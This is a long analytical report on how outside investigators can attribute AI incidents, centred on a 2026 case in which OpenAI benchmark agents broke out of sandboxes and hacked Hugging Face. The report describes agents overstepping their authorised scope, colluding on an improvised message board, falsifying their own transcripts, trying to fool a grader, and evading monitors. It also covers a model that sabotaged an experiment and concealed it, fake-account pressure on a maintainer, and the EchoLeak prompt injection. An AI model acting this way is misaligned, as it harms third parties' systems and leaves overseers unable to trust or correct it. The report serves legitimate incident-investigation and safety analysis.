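The witnesses disagreed about whether the board should have subpoena power. Wheeler wanted it for an independent board but not for the existing one, whose industry members might be demanding information from competitors. Miller thought it was too early, because CISA was still writing rules on which incidents companies must report, and he feared it would damage CISA's relations with industry. Herr replied that incident reports were only the label on the folder, and that an investigator needs the contents.

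### The defenders' reply

Robert Silvers, the board's chair, supported the bill but expected to need subpoenas only rarely. The Record quoted him as saying that the NTSB "almost never uses" its subpoenas because companies cooperate. But those companies know that the NTSB can compel them if they refuse.

The Microsoft report is a stronger defence of the board. It examined a specific failure in much more detail than critics of the earlier reports could have expected, and the members criticised one of the world's most powerful companies despite their links to industry and government. The security researcher Adam Shostack, in *CSRB Report on Microsoft* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called it a "well-earned rebuke" and thought the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, saw significant effort by Microsoft to improve its security. However,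 Joyce had sat on the board, and Microsoft had announced its main security programme in November 2023, before the report came out. Greene (2025), in Lawfare, defended the structure as vital to US cybersecurity but accepted that it could be better.

### Dismissal and status in late 2026

In 2024 the board began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against US telephone companies, but it never finished. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board. The acting secretary's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

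Four Democratic senators asked DHS in May 2025 to restore the board. In their letter, they wrongly credited it with a SolarWinds investigation (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted DHS to review the board's structure before appointing anyone, because he saw no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest.

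News reports generally called the board "disbanded". SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* describes a memo that ended the memberships, and by late November 2026 DHS had announced no replacements. That month Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA all suffered serious outages. Hanson found that each had explained its own failure, but no federal agency had examined the outages together. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, thought the organisations' explanations might be accurate but were self-serving, and wanted an independent investigation. Two bills to create a successor were in committee and would expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passed them first. Johnson (2026) describes one of them in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*.

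### What voluntary cooperation can and cannot deliver

The Microsoft case is good evidence that a board without legal powers can get a company to reveal embarrassing facts. But Microsoft probably had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because the victims of the breach included government agencies that buy its services, and refusing would have looked very bad. A company with fewer government customers might reveal less.

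Because it depended on cooperation, the board also had to rely on Microsoft's word. The report's footnotes on the key theft cite meetings with Microsoft and its written answers, and Microsoft's own staff tested the 46 hypotheses. The board believed Microsoft had answered its questions as well as it could, but it had no power to search the company's systems to check. Many other footnotes read only "Anonymized", so readers cannot check those sources the way they could with an NTSB docket.

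The government obtained some valuable evidence by compulsion, using legal process early in the response to get a copy of a server the hackers had rented. Microsoft also said the law prevented it from giving employers the names of staff whose personal accounts had been hacked, and it suggested that the government get a warrant. An AI company holding customers' conversations could be just as willing to help and face the same kind of restriction.

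The board's record provides very little evidence about companies that refuse to cooperate. In its Microsoft report, the board thanked the parties "that provided timely responses" but did not say whether anyone else declined. If the board passed over SolarWinds because it expected too little cooperation, the cases it completed were the easier ones.

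## What could outside investigators see in the AI intrusions of 2026?

Three researchers who examined OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 could not compel evidence, so they saw only what OpenAI chose to show them. The Cyber Safety Review Board was limited in the same way when it reviewed Microsoft, although the researchers probably saw more of the raw records than the board did. The researchers also recorded what OpenAI gave them and when, so their account shows how an outsider's conclusions change as access grows.

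### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require turning a known software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that only a successful attack should reveal. Many of the tasks are probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

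After a short pause, OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment that should have been sealed. Some of them, mostly ones stuck on impossible tasks, found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal service, and they also reached the internet. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

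OpenAI had missed several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed the shared service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI applied fixes and resumed testing two days later.

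Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the connection to the intrusion on 20 July, and the company disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

### The terms of the outside investigation

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, up from the two days originally planned. Their unpaid work used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

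The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI asked for the ExploitGym question. The other six closely resemble questions METR had published the day before in a proposal for investigating such incidents.

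However, the agreement left out parts of METR's proposal. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that investigators ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The OpenAI investigation covered the motives but not how training had produced them. It also didn't cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

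OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator control of the shared service on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's transcripts support the end date for Hugging Face. But agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on 19 July agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation did not cover either of these, OpenAI's safeguards, or OpenAI's handling of the incident.

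METR was free to describe the scope and terms. OpenAI used its right to redact other non-public information quite heavily:

- It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw chain of thought. The investigators' private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.
- It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.
- It removed figures such as the agents' budgets and how often their environments reset.

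The investigators negotiated wording to mark OpenAI's cuts. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on that, but they can see where most of the gaps are. The terms were also looser than ten months earlier, when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of a downloadable model. A nondisclosure agreement for that review required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for approval.

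### How the picture changed with access

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% of activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% of activity |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. When reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators received the full set late on the last day of their first visit, and they warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

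On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of records. They were willing to proceed without these records as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that they do so, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time.

The investigators then checked how much of the relevant activity their 285 transcripts covered. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and found 15 about the attack on Hugging Face. It searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15 messages and found only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger version of the test and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so even a reasonable search by the company had missed most of the relevant activity.

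OpenAI collected a more complete set of 1,196 transcripts, this time using a simple search for agents that had used the board, and invited the investigators back. When METR repeated the test with 100 messages, it found the exact action behind 93 of them and the responsible agent for six more.

This test is probably the most reusable part of the investigation. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company's sample is representative, and here they could quantify what was missing. However, both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the test could not reveal activity that was absent from both.

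The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR's report would have missed this if OpenAI had limited access to the original two days.

### What the agents' reasoning showed

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on one internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual cybersecurity filters. METR could not rule out that a few agents used other models.

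According to METR, the agents had developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, so they could already produce the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. The transcripts suggest that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. News reports generally described the attack instead as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

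OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts. The agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags.

METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new participants. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought interest in the scorer was often hard to tell apart from interest in solutions.

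OpenAI's own report, published the same day, 26 August, is closer to the news reports and describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. That would not help much if they were trying to fool the scorer, and so working against the method developers use to judge a model. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside METR's scope, so nobody reconciled the two accounts.

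The transcripts are clearer on whether the agents knew they lacked permission. The agents' instructions limited them to one specified vulnerability. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

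Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another, which had itself found the stolen credentials, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six that considered doing so, and one of those decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

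The agents tried to hide things, mostly from software. At least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in every case METR examined, they wanted to trick the scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted Hugging Face. In one, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a description that made it look like routine diagnostics.

### What METR could not see or test

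The investigators could not run the model responsible for about 95% of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. This ruled out the most informative experiments, such as removing the other agents' messages and rerunning an agent from just before it joined the attack. The investigators had to infer causes from what the agents wrote at the time.

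The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example after asking its computer for the date. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to follow the attack by the hour, but perhaps not to establish which of two agents acted first.

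Some activity was missing from the records. Resets had wiped parts of many transcripts, and others stopped early. Agents also communicated in places that the message board data did not cover. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

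At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of tool use, in which the command or result shown did not match what had happened. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests. However, its automated search missed some known cases, and an agent that falsified its record skilfully would be much harder to catch.

OpenAI wrote that none of the manipulation it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet the investigators found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's monitors may read a different record, or OpenAI may have meant that no agent had edited an entry afterwards. Readers can't tell which explanation is right, so they don't know how far to trust the other transcripts.

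Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the attackers. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. Its summary of the disguised code change did not make clear that the change was malicious.

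METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A model from another company would not have shared the attackers' training, but using one would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's system read its models' raw reasoning. METR also points out that an investigation on this scale would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available, though OpenAI chose how much time to allow.

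### OpenAI's explanation of the training

Because METR could not examine training, the only detailed explanation of how the models came to behave this way is OpenAI's own. Its researchers searched the models' reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that led to the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it exactly and received a reward.

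OpenAI found a similar pattern in how agents communicated. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this to improvised channels. Serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs. The impossible tasks made the problem worse. Models had failed to solve only 22% of ExploitGym's tasks, but those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

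This explanation is plausible, and parts of it embarrass OpenAI, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against. OpenAI's chart of agents probing their environment covers only "some part of training" for one run, and METR saw none of the underlying records.

OpenAI also called the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. This claim needed an outside check more than most, but the agreed scope ruled one out. There is some evidence against the claim. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. A letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal, reproduced by Capitol Releases, cites an OpenAI employee who told Time that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while".

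The two reports complement each other in places. Forlini (2026) noticed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the prompt its researchers gave the agents and the messages the agents wrote to each other. METR described the substance of the instructions and quoted many of the messages. OpenAI covered the events in May, its own slow response and the later compromise of its infrastructure.

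The accounts can differ even on simple facts. METR wrote that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI wrote that an agent found 14. They may be counting different things, but an investigator with authority over both accounts would have asked why the numbers differ.

### Was the investigation independent?

Fortune (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Wildeford compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators get only days to read the documents. In a letter released in September, Senator Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, charged that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

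The charge about the week is nearly right. The agreed period was 18 days, but almost every transcript came from the last seven.

The comparison with destroyed wreckage is less accurate. OpenAI did wipe compromised machines and begin rebuilding systems in its first response, which is normal in computer security but unthinkable at a crash site. But it kept the transcripts, the main message board and the model. It is unclear whether the messages on an earlier board survive. OpenAI told METR that switching to a new copy of the service on 6 July had erased them all, but its own report describes preserving the old service's storage the day before. METR saw only one transcript from that period.

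Other critics focused on what the dates left out. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI seemed even more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers also found nearly 20,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on public websites, which they could read without OpenAI's permission. Fortune reported that OpenAI had apparently decided not to disclose the posts on a German wiki.

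Members of Congress wanted to see the records. When Representative Casar requested logs from OpenAI, the company referred him to its own publications and to the METR and Redwood report. In a letter published by his office, he complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry and objected that OpenAI "redacted many important details" from its report. A company can therefore cite a voluntary outside review when officials ask for evidence, even though the reviewers in this case had no right to publish that evidence.

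In its defence, METR points partly to what it obtained. OpenAI's staff answered questions during a busy period, nine of its researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth, and the company provided more data when asked. The investigators also worried that if this experience went badly, developers might not invite outsiders in after future incidents. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

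Platformer made a related point in OpenAI's favour, which is that no law required it to publish this much detail.

Both sides have a good case, because one is judging METR's findings and the other is judging the terms it worked under. The published findings do not look like the work of people OpenAI controlled. They include evidence of falsified transcripts and of hundreds of agents that knowingly exceeded their instructions, and the investigators were frank about what they could not establish. But OpenAI chose the dates, had to approve the questions, held all the data and could cut the text. An NTSB investigator would accept none of those terms. METR did its analysis independently but on OpenAI's terms, and a future developer could offer worse terms or no access at all.

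### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic investigated its own incidents, and it held nearly all the evidence except the server records of the organisations its models had entered. According to BTW Media, Anthropic stopped the affected tests on 23 July and notified the three organisations four days later. It reported no evidence that a model had pursued an independent goal. Its September correction also added a fourth incident, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

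That correction is a reason for caution about METR's findings on motive, which also rely on what agents wrote. METR could not run the kind of experiments that led Anthropic to change its answer. Still, the statements from OpenAI's agents are less suspect than those from Anthropic's models, which excused their attacks by writing that the target systems were simulated. OpenAI's agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions and carried on, and it is hard to see why a model would invent that.

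During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute held the instructions, the transcripts and its own network records, while Anthropic held the model's weights.

The institute replayed the scenario and published the results in October. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. When the institute asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. So, at least in the replays, a mistaken belief that the target was fake can't fully explain the attacks. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

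So two organisations with different records examined the same event, which did not fully happen in the Hugging Face investigation. But the institute was not neutral, because it had designed the test, left internet access on and run the model without its cybersecurity safeguards.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, but it does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. Its 20 October review of Anthropic instead assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could reach that judgement only because it had access to unpublished material, so readers cannot check it.

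### Which attribution questions did they answer?

| Inquiry | Machine or account | Model | Instructions | Why it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Relied on the companies | Yes, from OpenAI's records | Yes, in substance | Motives the agents wrote down, but not their origin |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face | Yes, with Hugging Face | Yes | Known but not published | Offered an explanation from training that METR did not check |
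| Anthropic on its own incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, after changing its answer |
| UK AI Security Institute on its own test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through replays |
| METR on Anthropic's incidents | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished | Apparently unpublished |

The outside investigators added little to what was known about which machine or account was responsible. OpenAI and Hugging Face had matched the stolen credentials before METR arrived, and METR relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details.

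OpenAI's researchers had given the agents a task and a restriction, but agents that reached the message board also received requests and assignments from other agents. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents might have treated such messages as legitimate instructions because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. If so, the agents were partly following instructions from the wrong source. METR could not investigate this explanation because it concerned training.

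The idea is still testable. OpenAI moved the main model's weights to restricted storage and did not report deleting them. Someone with access could run the model on the same impossible tasks, with and without messages from other agents, and count how often it attacks.

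## Which evidence separates a misaligned AI from a human attacker or a software fault?

That experiment could separate two explanations because they predict different numbers of attacks. Removing the messages should reduce the attacks if the agents attacked because other agents urged them to, but should make little difference if the impossible tasks were enough on their own. Investigators can judge any record the same way, by whether it fits one explanation better than the others. A server log of a stolen password in use at 2 a.m. fits a criminal, a hijacked agent, a poorly isolated test and a misaligned model about equally well. An email in the agent's input that contains a hidden command fits the hijacked agent far better than the others.

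### What each record can rule out

The table applies this standard to the main kinds of record. "Planted instructions" means prompt injections. A dash means the record has little bearing on the explanation.

| Record | Human direction | Planted instructions | Configuration or software fault | Misaligned action | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment data | Points to an account, but not to who was using it | – | – | – | May link several accounts to one operator |
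| System and user prompts | Can confirm an order to attack; a vague goal leaves the question open | Cannot exclude them, because they arrive later | Reveal a wrong or contradictory instruction | Show whether the act broke a restriction | Show the human's share |
| Transcripts | Show whether a person stepped in during the run | Can nearly exclude them if every input survives | Show errors that reached the model, but not hidden ones | Can show that the agent noted a limit and went on; cannot prove why | Show the order in which causes came in |
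| Tool and network logs | Reveal commands that did not come from the agent | Show where the text came from | Show whether a barrier was open | Confirm the acts, not the reasons | Separate the agent's acts from a person's |
| Monitor alerts | Show what staff knew and decided | May flag the text; silence proves little | Help date the first odd behaviour | May flag the act; silence proves little | Show where oversight failed |
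| Software versions | Show who changed a prompt or tool | Show which filters were running | Can tie the start of the trouble to an update | Identify the model to test | Separate a model change from a software change |
| Weights | Can reveal a substituted model, but not who swapped it | Allow a rerun without the text | Allow a rerun with the fault fixed | Allow a rerun with the restriction made unmistakable | Allow tests of causes separately and together |
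| Training data | Can reveal poisoned examples, but not always who planted them | – | Can reveal that training rewarded the wrong thing | May show where a tendency came from | Can link a tendency to an earlier human error |

Account data is often the easiest record to get. Staeves and colleagues note that usage and billing logs may be the only evidence when investigators cannot access the model. Police can use these logs to find a suspect, but the billing record is the same whether a customer's agent was hijacked or misbehaved on its own.

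Prompts can quickly reveal the cause of an incident. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. From the conversations alone, a reader could have suspected biased training, a bug or an intruder. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's explanation that a change to the system prompt had directed Grok's response on a political topic. An investigator could check this by comparing the old and new prompts, and the edit history should show whose account made the change.

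A prompt with no order to attack is much weaker evidence. A criminal could give an agent a broad goal, run it repeatedly until it happens to break into something useful, and then blame the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the unpredictability of AI systems can give attackers this kind of plausible deniability. One transcript would probably not reveal this, but the account's other runs might.

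Version records narrow the search for a cause but don't always identify it. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The date pointed to the update, but even with every record it had kept, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had done harm in combination.

The absence of an alert is weak evidence against misalignment because monitors miss things. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

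Incidents often combine these causes, and people who agree on every record of an incident can still disagree about what to call it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found that across dozens of AI breaches, humans set the objective and the agents improvised the means. Mitchell, one of the experts interviewed by Scientific American, emphasises the role of the humans, who built agents to find exploits and placed them in flawed or permissive environments: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasises that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised.

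Mitchell asks whether the incident would have happened without the human decisions, while Hobbhahn asks whether the agents would act the same way elsewhere. Network logs and configuration files help answer the first question. The second requires evidence from many incidents or from experiments on the model.

Investigators also need positive evidence of misaligned action, because the model may have made a mistake even if they find no hacker, planted command or bug. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes a model that works as built and still does harm, with no attack involved. To establish misaligned action, an investigator would have to show that a restriction applied, that the agent's input made this clear, and that a misreading does not explain what the agent did next.

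### Three frameworks for organising the evidence

Ezell and colleagues describe a causal chain with three links: system factors (such as training and scaffolding), contextual factors (such as an ambiguous request or a planted command) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

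They match these causes to three categories of information:

- Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffolding.
- System documentation and access covers change logs, settings, and the ability to run the same version again.
- Tool information covers what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before and after.

User prompts and web pages mainly help identify contextual factors, and change logs mainly help identify system factors. The AI's reasoning and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause.

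The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The planted command was clearly part of the cause, but the public information didn't show why the model followed it. The model may have failed to distinguish the command from a user's request, or it may have recognized the command as malicious and complied anyway. A better filter might help in both cases, but the second would also mean that the model itself had a serious problem. Ezell and colleagues want the model's reasoning, the intermediate prompts and the change logs in order to distinguish the two cases.

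Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model, published in August 2026, divides an investigation by the investigator's three possible levels of access and by four phases of work: collection, preservation, analysis and reporting. It also ranks evidence by how fast it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run a model may be overwritten between requests. The exact input is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Server logs, if they exist, last longer, and weights and training data are the most stable.

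The developer usually keeps the stable evidence, which often explains the most. The victim, who notices the harm first, has access to the least evidence.

FALC, the life-cycle model by Staeves and colleagues, groups sources of evidence by seven stages of an AI system's life: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger product, deployment, and use. The stages have no set order, because an investigator who suspects a fault at one stage may find the proof at another. For example, a test report from the governance stage might show that strange behaviour began before a suspected attacker had access.

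The paper then pairs each kind of evidence with a question and rates whether existing forensic techniques can answer it. It rates them favourably for determining whether someone replaced the model during deployment and what the AI did, but says that linking the AI's actions to a user's input requires new techniques. This gap is serious because, according to the paper, investigators can attribute an AI system's malicious act to a person only by linking cause and action.

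These frameworks are useful checklists, but nobody has shown that they lead to correct findings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that no one has evaluated their workflow across real investigations. Staeves and colleagues tested FALC on one case, the Tempe crash.

### One incident, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a financial firm whose agent promoted a fraudulent product and made an unauthorised transaction. The case is useful for examining what each party's evidence can establish.

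The firm's replay rules out the suspect document as the sole cause, and its logs rule out a failure to run a transaction check. But a check can run as configured and still contain a bad rule. The document might also have contributed in combination with a change in the model, which the firm could not examine.

The provider found the poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data by estimating which training examples most influenced an output. The paper's rating of high confidence seems generous, given its warning about such methods.

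A stronger test would run the model from before the fine-tuning and the model from after it, each with and without the suspect document. If the fine-tuned model promotes the product either way and the older one never does, the poisoned examples were enough to cause the behaviour. If the behaviour appears only when the fine-tuned model reads the document, the examples and the document caused it together. Neither result shows who planted the examples, so an investigator would turn to ordinary evidence from FALC's data stages, such as access logs and records of where the firm's supplier bought its data.

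The regulator had only transcripts and version labels, so it had to work from a surrogate, a model that imitates the original's outputs. The surrogate could show a pattern of harmful advice but not its source.

The firm's final report graded its confidence in each claim separately: high that the training had been poisoned, medium for the route through the firm's systems, and low for the behaviour clients had seen, because the model had since changed. Separate grades are good practice when an incident has mixed causes, but here the claim with the highest grade depended entirely on the provider, which had sold the faulty product.

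### METR's questions and the access they need

On 28 July 2026 METR published a list of questions for outside investigators, having already seen many cases that might call for outside investigation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

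The Decoder lists METR's questions and the access it wants separately, so the pairing in this table is an inference.

| Question | Access it probably needs |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards? | Complete transcripts, the test environment and interviews with staff |
| How did the agents' reasoning develop during the incident? | Complete transcripts |
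| Did agents take steps to deceive people, or collude with each other? | Complete transcripts from every agent involved |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the models in similar situations |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it emerge suddenly? | Training data, searched with an AI classifier, and interviews with staff |
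| Would the developer's planned fixes deal with the cause? | The ability to run the models with the fixes in place |

To study training more deeply, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and measuring how the resulting model changes. Fully retraining a leading model would be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller models or short stretches of training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but accepts that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

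The last three questions matter most to anyone deciding whether to keep using a model, and investigators cannot answer them from transcripts alone. OpenAI's outside investigators could not run the main model, and the agreed scope of their work excluded all three questions.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). But investigating a single incident is different from reviewing a company's general risks, and may require different records.

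### What logs can settle without the weights

Weights allow an investigator to test the model itself, by rerunning it under changed conditions and examining its internal activity.

Complete and genuine logs can usually show which account started a run, what the agent's instructions were, whether a person sent commands along the way, and what the agent did. They can also show that a supposedly sealed test had an internet connection. This may be enough for a police force deciding whether to look for a suspect, or a company deciding which connection to close.

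Logs can also show that an explanation is false. If a developer blames a planted command, the command should appear in the agent's input before the behaviour it supposedly caused. If a customer claims that the agent acted alone, the tool records should contain no commands typed by hand.

Logs are much weaker evidence of what would have happened under different conditions, which is what a claim about cause asserts. Suppose the freight broker's agent had both an ambiguous email about the supplier's password and an instruction to clear every invoice by the end of the month. A perfect log would show that both were present, but not whether the agent would still have logged in if it had received only one of them.

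### Is it enough to read the prompts and the reasoning?

An investigator who has the full instructions and the agent's chain of thought might see little need for other evidence, and the Hugging Face case gives this view some support. Server logs could show that agents had broken in, but only the transcripts suggested that they were after the scorer. Ezell and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests.

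A model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its action. It may omit a real influence, or justify a choice the model would have made anyway. Training can make this worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which strong penalties for reasoning about cheating led models to hide the undesirable behaviour. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence if the developer penalised reasoning about misbehaviour during training, and investigators can't tell from the transcript whether that happened.

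A case from Anthropic's alignment researchers shows how sabotage can look like a software fault. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on an AI experiment it objected to, replaced the numbers the experiment depended on with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed this only when asked directly what it had done. An engineer who found the zeros later could easily have taken them for a bug. Because a model's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted, the researchers also examined similar runs and how the behaviour changed when they altered the conditions.

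An agent's written reasoning still deserves some weight, depending on what it contains. An admission, like those from OpenAI's agents, is stronger evidence than an excuse. An omission is the weakest evidence, because an agent can act on something without writing it down.

Prompts and reasoning are therefore enough to support some findings against a model, but rarely enough to clear one. The clearest warning comes from Anthropic, which relied on what its models wrote and later reversed its conclusions about its own incidents.

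### Do weights help if nobody can read intent from them?

Model weights might still not help an investigator. They are billions of numbers, and no one can identify which ones encode an intention. Staeves and colleagues would often examine the model itself last. Researchers have not quantified the uncertainty in the results of methods for explaining a model's output, or evaluated those methods as forensic tools. An investigator also cannot reliably tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer introduced a property on purpose.

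Although this is a good argument against a finding that rests on interpretability alone, it does little to justify denying investigators access to the model, because running the model is the most useful thing they can do with it after an incident.

Researchers at the UK AISI identified 12 features of an agent's environment that might influence unsanctioned behaviour. They built tests that varied each feature independently, ran several models on many combinations, and estimated how much each feature changed the rate of misbehaviour. An investigator could test the features of a real incident in the same way, without interpreting the model's weights.

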